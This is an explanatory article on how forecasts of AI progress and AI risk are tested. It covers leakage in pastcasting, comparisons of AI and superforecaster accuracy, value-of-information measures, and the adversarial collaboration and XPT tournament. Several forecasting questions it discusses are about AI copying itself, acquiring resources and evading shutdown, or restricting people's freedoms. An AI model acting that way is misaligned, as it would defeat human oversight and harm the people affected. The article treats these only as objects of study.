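Most search engines let users limit results by date, but the limit is unreliable because websites update old pages and add new headlines beside them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from before that month. One result, dated 14 January 2024, mentioned the prize.

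The order of search results can also reveal to a forecaster what later became important, even if every page predates the cutoff. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

FutureSearch prevents the first problem by serving saved copies, but it takes the order of results from a live Google search, so the second remains. Wang and colleagues rank their archive using only documents from before the forecast date. For current web pages, they use an AI reviewer that is given the date but not the question or the answer, because a reviewer given the answer might remove a genuine old forecast just because it turned out to be right. Their reviewer withheld 16% of the pages it checked.

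Comparing the agents' scores with different sources can show whether much later news still got through. The archive can't contain later news, so any benefit from leaks would have to appear as an extra gain from the web. The table shows the published results converted to Brier scores.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
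| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

For the three stronger models, the archive alone provides most of the improvement, so leaks can explain only a small part of it.

Even a low rate of leaks can matter, because agents read many search results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four layers of protection against leaks. About 1.5% of the search results that remained after these protections still leaked later information. If leaks are independent, an agent that uses 20 results has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. Many leaks will be irrelevant to the question, but a single relevant one can reveal the answer.

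### Were the questions chosen because of what happened?

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include this question only because she had already died. A model given the date of the test could work out the answer without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

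Questions written from old news have a similar problem, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset included a question that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

The safest remedy is to write the questions before anyone knows the answers and to grade all of them, including those where nothing happened. FutureSearch did roughly this for BTF-2, although it later removed some unclear questions. Wang and colleagues take events from calendars published before the forecast date and set thresholds by fixed rules, such as using the previous quarter's growth rate.

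Their first set also has this problem. AI models with access to the outcomes wrote some of the questions. The researchers also kept only questions that had answers by 17 September, 78 days after the forecast date, though some deadlines were as late as 184 days after it. A question with a December deadline could be included only if something settled it early, usually the event itself. The question about the Queen has the same flaw, which makes "yes" too common among the questions with the latest deadlines.

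### Why a ten-year test needs an old model

A test on the past can cover only the time since the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 2026, so in December 2026 the longest possible test covers about eight months. A ten-year test would need a model that knows nothing after 2016. No model from 2016 could do the task, so someone would have to train a new one using only text from 2016 or earlier.

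Several groups have trained models of this kind. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Its developers also used documents from the right year to make the examples that teach each model to follow instructions, because modern examples could give away later events. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, scored within a few percentage points of similarly sized ordinary models on standard tests. But Kimi K3, one of the agents in the table above, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 700 times as many.

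Economists have mostly used date-limited models to forecast stock returns from news. *DatedGPT* reports that models whose training data covered the outcome period had a significant advantage, while *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting bias as modest. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) calls the accuracy of its date-limited models a conservative lower bound. These results help measure leakage, but they provide little evidence about forecasts of events ten years away.

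Other models have much earlier training cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no text from after 1930. Its makers gave it short descriptions of later events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, this improbability rose sharply after 1930, peaked for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The test didn't measure forecasting accuracy, because the model gave no probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The makers plan to test how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons and whether it worsens less in larger models.

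Old texts can also leak later information, since a scanned book may include text added after publication. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

With a good enough series of dated models, researchers could give the same model questions that resolve one, five and ten years ahead and measure how quickly its accuracy falls. They could also check whether the models that did best at one year did best at ten, which a funder would want to know about any early score. They would still have to assume that the pattern holds for much stronger models. The people writing the questions would also know what had happened, so someone in 2026 writing questions for a model from 2016 will naturally think of pandemics and chatbots.

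A ten-year test also covers only one decade. A thousand questions about 2016 to 2026 would share the same pandemic and surge in AI, so a model could do well with a few lucky guesses. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 who thinks two candidates are equally likely to win a US presidential election. If the forecaster picks one as the winner and bases every forecast about 2025 on that choice, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of ranking first than a rival who forecasts honestly.

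### How do AI models compare with superforecasters?

Live tests avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but the results have to wait for the answers. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others from databases of share prices and similar data. A new system appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days.

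In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

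The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are given, and cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, found 442 that were significantly worse than the market price and none that were significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median wasn't significantly better than the market price either.

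Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. People still took the top four individual places.

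Live results can also be used to check pastcasting. FutureSearch says the rankings from its first test matched those on live questions. Its system leads its own benchmark, BTF-3, and came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament for bots. On ForecastBench, however, its best entry was 32nd of 588 at the start of December. Some of that difference may come from tuning the system on BTF-3, a risk FutureSearch acknowledges.

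None of these comparisons covers long horizons. The Cassi entry that *The copier line* singles out dates from May 2026, so its results so far cover less than seven months. Even the superforecasters' 2024 answers can have been tested over at most about two and a half years.

The accuracy of AI forecasts depends on the kind of question as well as the horizon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he reports that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. He also reports that both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

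## Which near-term questions bear on a distant AI outcome?

Nobody can yet test today's forecasters over ten years, so an organiser can instead ask them about events in the next few years that bear on the distant outcome. Someone interested in AI in 2040 might ask whether AI systems will complete month-long software projects unaided by the end of 2028. Answers to intermediate questions like this come soon enough to grade the people who forecast them. They also give everyone a reason to revise their forecasts for 2040, though a question that helps with revision may be useless for grading.

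### How much would the answer change a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and a 30% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, they will raise their estimate of the risk to 24%. If it doesn't, they will lower it to 4%. These numbers fit together, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. The estimate has a 30% chance of rising by 14 points and a 70% chance of falling by 6, so the expected shift is

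0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points.

Another sign, also with a 30% chance, might move the estimate only to 11.7% if it appears and 9.3% if it doesn't. The expected shift is then one percentage point, so the forecaster will know little more in 2030 than they do today.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, use a logarithmic measure called the value of information. Let *U* be the distant outcome, *C* the warning sign and *p* today's estimate of *U*. The value of information is

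P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* if *C*)) + (1 − P(*C*)) × *D*(P(*U* if not *C*)),

where *D*(*x*) = *x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)).

*D* is zero if the estimate stays at *p*, and it grows as the estimate moves away. The researchers then divide the result by the value of learning today whether *U* will happen, to express it as a share of the maximum possible information.

| Warning sign | Chance of the sign | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Expected shift | Share of maximum information |
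|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 30% | 24% | 4% | 8.4 points | 13% |
| Weak | 30% | 11.7% | 9.3% | 1 point | 0.2% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point | 2.4% |
| Certain knowledge of the outcome | 10% | 100% | 0% | 18 points | 100% |

Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the logarithmic scale because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. As the table shows, this scale also gives more credit to dramatic but unlikely signs. But a sign can be too unlikely to be worth asking about. Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper on existential risk gives the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly increase the risk of extinction but is extremely improbable. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would hardly change the risk. Karger and colleagues advise question writers to look for events between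 these extremes.

### Which answers favour one forecaster over another?

A near-term question may be informative about a distant outcome without helping to decide which forecaster to trust. Suppose forecasters A and B both give a warning sign a 30% chance of appearing. If it appears, A will put the risk of catastrophe at 24% and B will put it at 2%. But their forecasts of the sign will score the same whether or not it appears, so the result gives no reason to trust one over the other.

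Suppose forecasters A and B give a near-term event *C* probabilities P_A(*C*) and P_B(*C*). An observer who starts out trusting them equally should multiply the odds in A's favour by P_A(*C*)/P_B(*C*) if the event happens, and by (1 − P_A(*C*))/(1 − P_B(*C*)) if it doesn't. When both forecasters say 30%, both ratios are 1 and the odds stay even.

The two people who gave 70% and 30% to an AI system running a small company by 2032 are easier to tell apart. In the earlier example for consistency checks, they gave 90% and 50% to AI systems being able to do month-long software projects by 2028. If AI systems can do such projects by then, the ratio is 1.8, and the observer's confidence in the person who said 90% should rise from 50% to 64%. If they can't, the ratio is 0.2, and that confidence should fall from 50% to 17%.

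The answer would also narrow the gap between their forecasts for 2032, which is now 40 points. After a "yes" they would say 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. After a "no" they would say 25% and 10%, a gap of 15 points.

The rest of the gap concerns the link between the two events, which the 2028 answer doesn't test. If the projects arrive, the observer will have to wait until 2032 to compare 75% and 50% with the outcome, and one outcome is weak evidence about either number. Nobody can then check the 25% and 10%, which applied only if the projects didn't arrive. The wait is far longer for a catastrophe by 2100, so someone who uses intermediate questions to choose between forecasts for 2100 has to assume that people who foresee the early steps also understand where they lead.

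### Sceptics and worried experts look for a shared test

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough search for intermediate questions about AI risk. It followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts rated the risk of extinction from AI much higher than superforecasters did. The institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

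The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The initial median forecast was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and suggest questions. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas for questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. The researchers wrote up the most promising, and participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and one-hour forecasts on four. For each question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe after a "yes". The researchers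 calculated the risk after a "no" from these answers.

By the end of the debate, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% on the other side. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, not to the debate. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

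The table shows five of the questions. The information columns give the share of the maximum for the median member of each group. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, again on a logarithmic scale.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Information, concerned | Information, sceptics | Change in disagreement |
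|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.9% | −5.4% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −2.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.4% | 1.2% | −0.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
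| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.4% | 0.0% | +10.3% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Such a question is easy to resolve, but it leaves open what evidence would persuade those people. The answer can also widen the disagreement between the groups. Most sceptics wouldn't care if the five safety researchers became less worried. The concerned group would, but they thought this unlikely and would become slightly more worried if it didn't happen.

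### How much of the gap would the best question close?

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions.

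Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the question resolves "yes", Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it resolves "no", Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%, which makes the average future gap about 21.7 points. On their logarithmic scale, the reduction in the gap is 5.35%, which they translate into a gap of 21.48 points.

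This small reduction comes entirely from the pair's disagreement about how likely a "yes" is. A forecaster's possible future estimates must average out to their present one, so if both people gave a "yes" the same chance, the expected gap between them in percentage points would stay the same, as long as the same person remained higher. The expected gap is 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes" and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%.

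The same rule explains why no question could be expected to move the sceptics far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The researchers didn't ask how people would change their forecasts if several events happened together, so nobody can simply add up the effects of the separate questions.

Each participant's own most informative question did better, with a median share of the maximum of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. But picking the best of more than 30 hurried forecasts per person favours answers that are high by chance, and the forecasts weren't very stable. On the question about dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median chance of a "yes" was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, although the wording was almost the same.

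That question would be more useful for judging the groups' near-term forecasts than for settling their argument about 2100. Given the one-hour medians of 25% and 1%, a "yes" would be 25 times as likely under the concerned group's view. After a "yes", an observer who had trusted the groups equally should be 96% confident in the concerned group's near-term view. A "no" would be much weaker evidence for the sceptics, lowering the observer's confidence in that view only from 50% to 43%.

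Most of the questions don't close until 2030. Grading them as they resolve would be misleading because nearly all the early answers will be "yes", as with the pastcasting questions that had late deadlines. Early grades would therefore favour whichever group gave higher probabilities, usually the concerned one.

Even answers to all the near-term questions won't show how well those questions predict the outcome in 2100. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether people should trust a group's forecast for 2100 if the group turns out to be mostly right about 2030, and leaves the question open. Participants also disagreed about whether some developments would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The most informative question for the concerned group was a longer-range one, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of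 the 22 participants said this would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

### Clusters and trees

The simplest way to find intermediate questions is to ask informed people for several early signs of the same outcome. Karger and colleagues call such a set a question cluster. In their example, experts in 2015 suggested three early signs that AI would cause major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. Each sign should be closely related to the outcome but not to the other signs.

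Many AI indicators overlap, and counting them as independent evidence can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Suppose the outcome has a 10% chance, and each of three signs doubles the odds. If the signs are independent given the outcome, together they multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability to 47%. If they are three measurements of the same trend, they double the odds only once, and the probability rises to 18%.

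Karger and colleagues proposed clusters without testing them, and acknowledged that they had no objective way to check whether the experts had picked good signs. They also proposed a more demanding method, the conditional tree. A tree starts with an early event and splits into a branch where it happens and one where it doesn't. Each branch then has its own probability for a later event, and so on to the final outcome. The authors would judge each split by what they call an Evidence Ratio:

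difference between the average forecasts on the two branches ÷ average spread of forecasts within a branch.

The denominator includes a small constant so that it is never zero. If forecasters average 24% on one branch and 4% on the other, and the standard deviation within each branch is 10 points, the ratio is the 20-point gap divided by 10, or 2. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series would score close to zero, because it shouldn't change anyone's forecast about AI. The measure gives higher scores to events when forecasters agree on what they mean, but the forecasters could all be wrong. Despite its name, it doesn't compare two forecasters' records as P_A(*C*)/P_B(*C*) does.

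In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a version of the method. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which plausible events would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, gave quick forecasts on all 75 and then spent about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. They did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

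Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (*p* = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Some of this advantage must have come from how the researchers selected the questions. They chose the 13 questions partly because the same superforecasters had rated them highly in the first round, and chose the platform questions for their popularity. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the interviews contributed. On average, the interview questions resolving by 2030 provided only 1.2% of the maximum information.

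Single answers had a large effect on the rankings. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be preventing many people from doing things such as using their money, voting or moving freely. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum, mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer alone scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum.

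Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. If all four events happened, which they thought less than 3% likely, their average estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%. Several events together can evidently change the estimate much more than any one of them. But the 0.94% was nearly four times the average from the main survey several months earlier, mostly because two people changed their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that intervening events or thinking through the scenarios could explain the change.

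All these scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds. A forecaster with a mistaken idea of how AI could cause extinction will find the wrong signs informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, from 2030 onward, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. That would be a useful test of how well they predict their own revisions, though they could pass it and still be wrong about 2100.

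### Are benchmarks good intermediate questions?

AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, make convenient intermediate questions because a score is either above a threshold or it isn't. Karger and colleagues' 2022 sample tree begins with whether AI will score above 70% on a programming benchmark called APPS by 2030. In their made-up numbers, if AI scores above 70%, there is a 45% chance of explosive economic growth by 2045. The chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 is then 20% with that growth and 8% without it, or 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4% overall. If AI doesn't score above 70%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1.4%.

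The obvious objection is that a test score is weak evidence about a distant outcome. A model may do well on set programming problems without having much effect on the economy, let alone on the survival of humanity. Even if everyone accepts the score, nobody can grade the link between it and the distant outcome. The adversarial collaboration gives the objection some support. Questions about AI's progress in coding and in solving new mathematical problems provided less than 0.5% of the maximum information for the median concerned participant, and none for the median sceptic.

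Asking about real effects instead doesn't necessarily help. The question about US economic growth had no value to the median member of each group. Several participants pointed out that 4% growth wouldn't be very unusual historically and could have little to do with AI. A question about AI-written apps reaching Apple's top ten and AI-written review articles appearing in good journals was no more useful. But in the conditional trees study, a more specific economic question, about whether deep learning revenue would double every two years until 2030, ranked second among the superforecasters' questions for that date.

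Another reply is that benchmarks could measure something closer to what people fear. The Forecasting Research Institute expects that better benchmarks may lead to better questions, and the question about copying, resources and shutdown already depends on a test of dangerous abilities. But a sceptic warned that even there the result might be a "Yes, but only barely". Rosenberg and colleagues add that people may picture different events when they forecast what a "yes" would mean. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a model resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that technically meets the definition.

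Karger and colleagues use a mixture of questions, some easy to resolve and others plainly relevant, so that the argument doesn't depend on any single benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues similarly combine benchmark results with a survey of safety researchers in one question, about whether anyone will have built a safe and highly capable AI system by 2070. This makes the question more relevant, but its answer then depends partly on opinion.

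A benchmark without a strong link to catastrophe can still help to grade forecasters if they disagree about what the score will be. It could separate someone who expects fast progress from someone who expects slow progress. It would have done little to separate the two sides in the adversarial collaboration, because they gave the coding question similar chances, 65% in the concerned group and 70% among the sceptics. The two sides even agreed about the chance of much more powerful AI, but disagreed about what would happen after it arrived. The concerned group's median chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%.

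## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) preceded the adversarial collaboration and was much larger. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast events in the near and distant future and to predict each other's answers. Researchers can therefore compare people's estimates of long-range risk with their accuracy on short-range questions and their skill at predicting other forecasters. The XPT is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether early scores are any guide to forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

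### How the tournament worked

Karger, who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others, describes its origins in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When he and Tetlock applied for a grant in 2021, many people relied on one philosopher, Toby Ord, for estimates of existential risks. Nobody had systematically asked a large group of experts and good forecasters the same precise questions about these risks. The team spent about six months writing definitions, and the definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

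The tournament probably had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the two totals the other way round, but a table in a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, which is more than the summary's total of 80.

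The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) cite figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

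The tournament had four stages. According to Clancy (2023) in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of only experts or only superforecasters. Later, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could update their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

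Clancy counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the questions would cover horizons of less than three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

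For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. In the original 2021 method, each person gave one number for both, so people who disagreed with the other team had a reason to hide it. With two numbers, someone can report a 20% risk and still score well by correctly predicting that others will say 2%. However, the score rewards only the prediction of other people's answers, so careful work on the risk itself is rewarded only if it improves that prediction or the written explanations, for which the organisers paid bonuses.

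### Did the best judges of opinion see less risk?

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Some participants blame the format. One recalls waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous people, and another doubts that written comment threads suit such complicated subjects. The adversarial collaboration later used calls and longer debates, but its two sides hardly moved closer together either.

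Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar reports the median forecasts about AI for all participants and for the top fifth by reciprocal score.

| Group | People | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
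| All AI experts | about 30 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy over long horizons, these results are a reason to give more weight to the lower estimates. Hadshar considers this plausible but says the evidence is insufficient.

The figures for experts are fragile because the median of five people is just the third-highest answer. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may have come from knowing their colleagues.

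People may also assume that others think much as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. When probabilities are very small, this habit can penalize worried people much more than unworried ones. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and the penalty is the squared distance from it in percentage points. Someone who believes 0.1% and guesses that the median is 0.5% misses by half a point. Someone who believes 10% and guesses 5% misses by four points, so their penalty is 64 times as large. People with low estimates would then get most of the best scores, whether or not AI is dangerous.

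### How accurate were the forecasts that have come due?

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the forecasts on them. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a typical member of the best group would do better than about 57% of the worst group.

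Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the subject, because someone who knew only the past figures could have matched it.

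The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical forecaster, which put it at about the 84th percentile of the group. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but the median didn't beat the trend. This partly supports proxy scoring, although the same group was badly wrong about AI.

### What did they expect of AI?

Three of the resolved AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes.

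| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The last column shows how much each result should raise an observer's odds that the experts had the better view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1, and an observer who began at 50% would become 98% confident in the experts. But all four depend on how quickly AI was improving. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the observer should be only about 68% to 79% confident.

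The Olympiad question also biases the comparison in favor of forecasters who expected fast progress, because the institute could grade it in 2025 only if AI had already succeeded. Without that question, superforecasters average 12% and experts 30%, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on it.

Other AI forecasts had proved wrong much earlier. Superforecasters in the tournament predicted how much developers would spend on the most expensive AI training run by 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute noted in 2023 that their forecast was already inaccurate. It must have been too low, because the record for the most expensive run can only rise. The amount of computing power a dollar could buy was also already outside the range the superforecasters had considered likely.

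On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

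The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This helped their scores on AI, which advanced quickly, and hurt their scores on green technology, which didn't. That may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so similar. The experts' better results on AI could therefore reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change in their own fields rather than a better understanding of AI.

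### Did more accurate people hold different views about 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100, and found no consistent pattern. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe.

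The analysis compares people's short-range accuracy with the size of their long-range estimates, because nobody knows yet how accurate the forecasts for 2100 are. It therefore doesn't prove that short-range accuracy fails to carry over to long horizons. Short-range accuracy could be an excellent guide to long-range accuracy and still have no correlation with the size of people's estimates. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 2%. Four skilled forecasters all say 2%, while two unskilled ones say 0% and another two say 4%. Both groups average 2%, so the correlation is zero even though only the skilled forecasters are right. A correlation can show only whether better forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates. To see whether they agree more closely, researchers would have to compare how widely the estimates vary within each group, and even close agreement wouldn't prove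 that the skilled forecasters were right.

The near-zero correlations may also have arisen because the camps disagreed mostly about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. One commenter on the announcement quotes the full report as finding surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. If two camps give similar answers about 2024, they will get similar scores on those questions, even if one of them is very wrong about 2100.

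Karger and colleagues suggest that people more freely looked for evidence to confirm their views as an embarrassing result became less likely. If so, the short-range questions measured how people forecast when they expect someone to check, which differs from how they forecast on the long-range questions.

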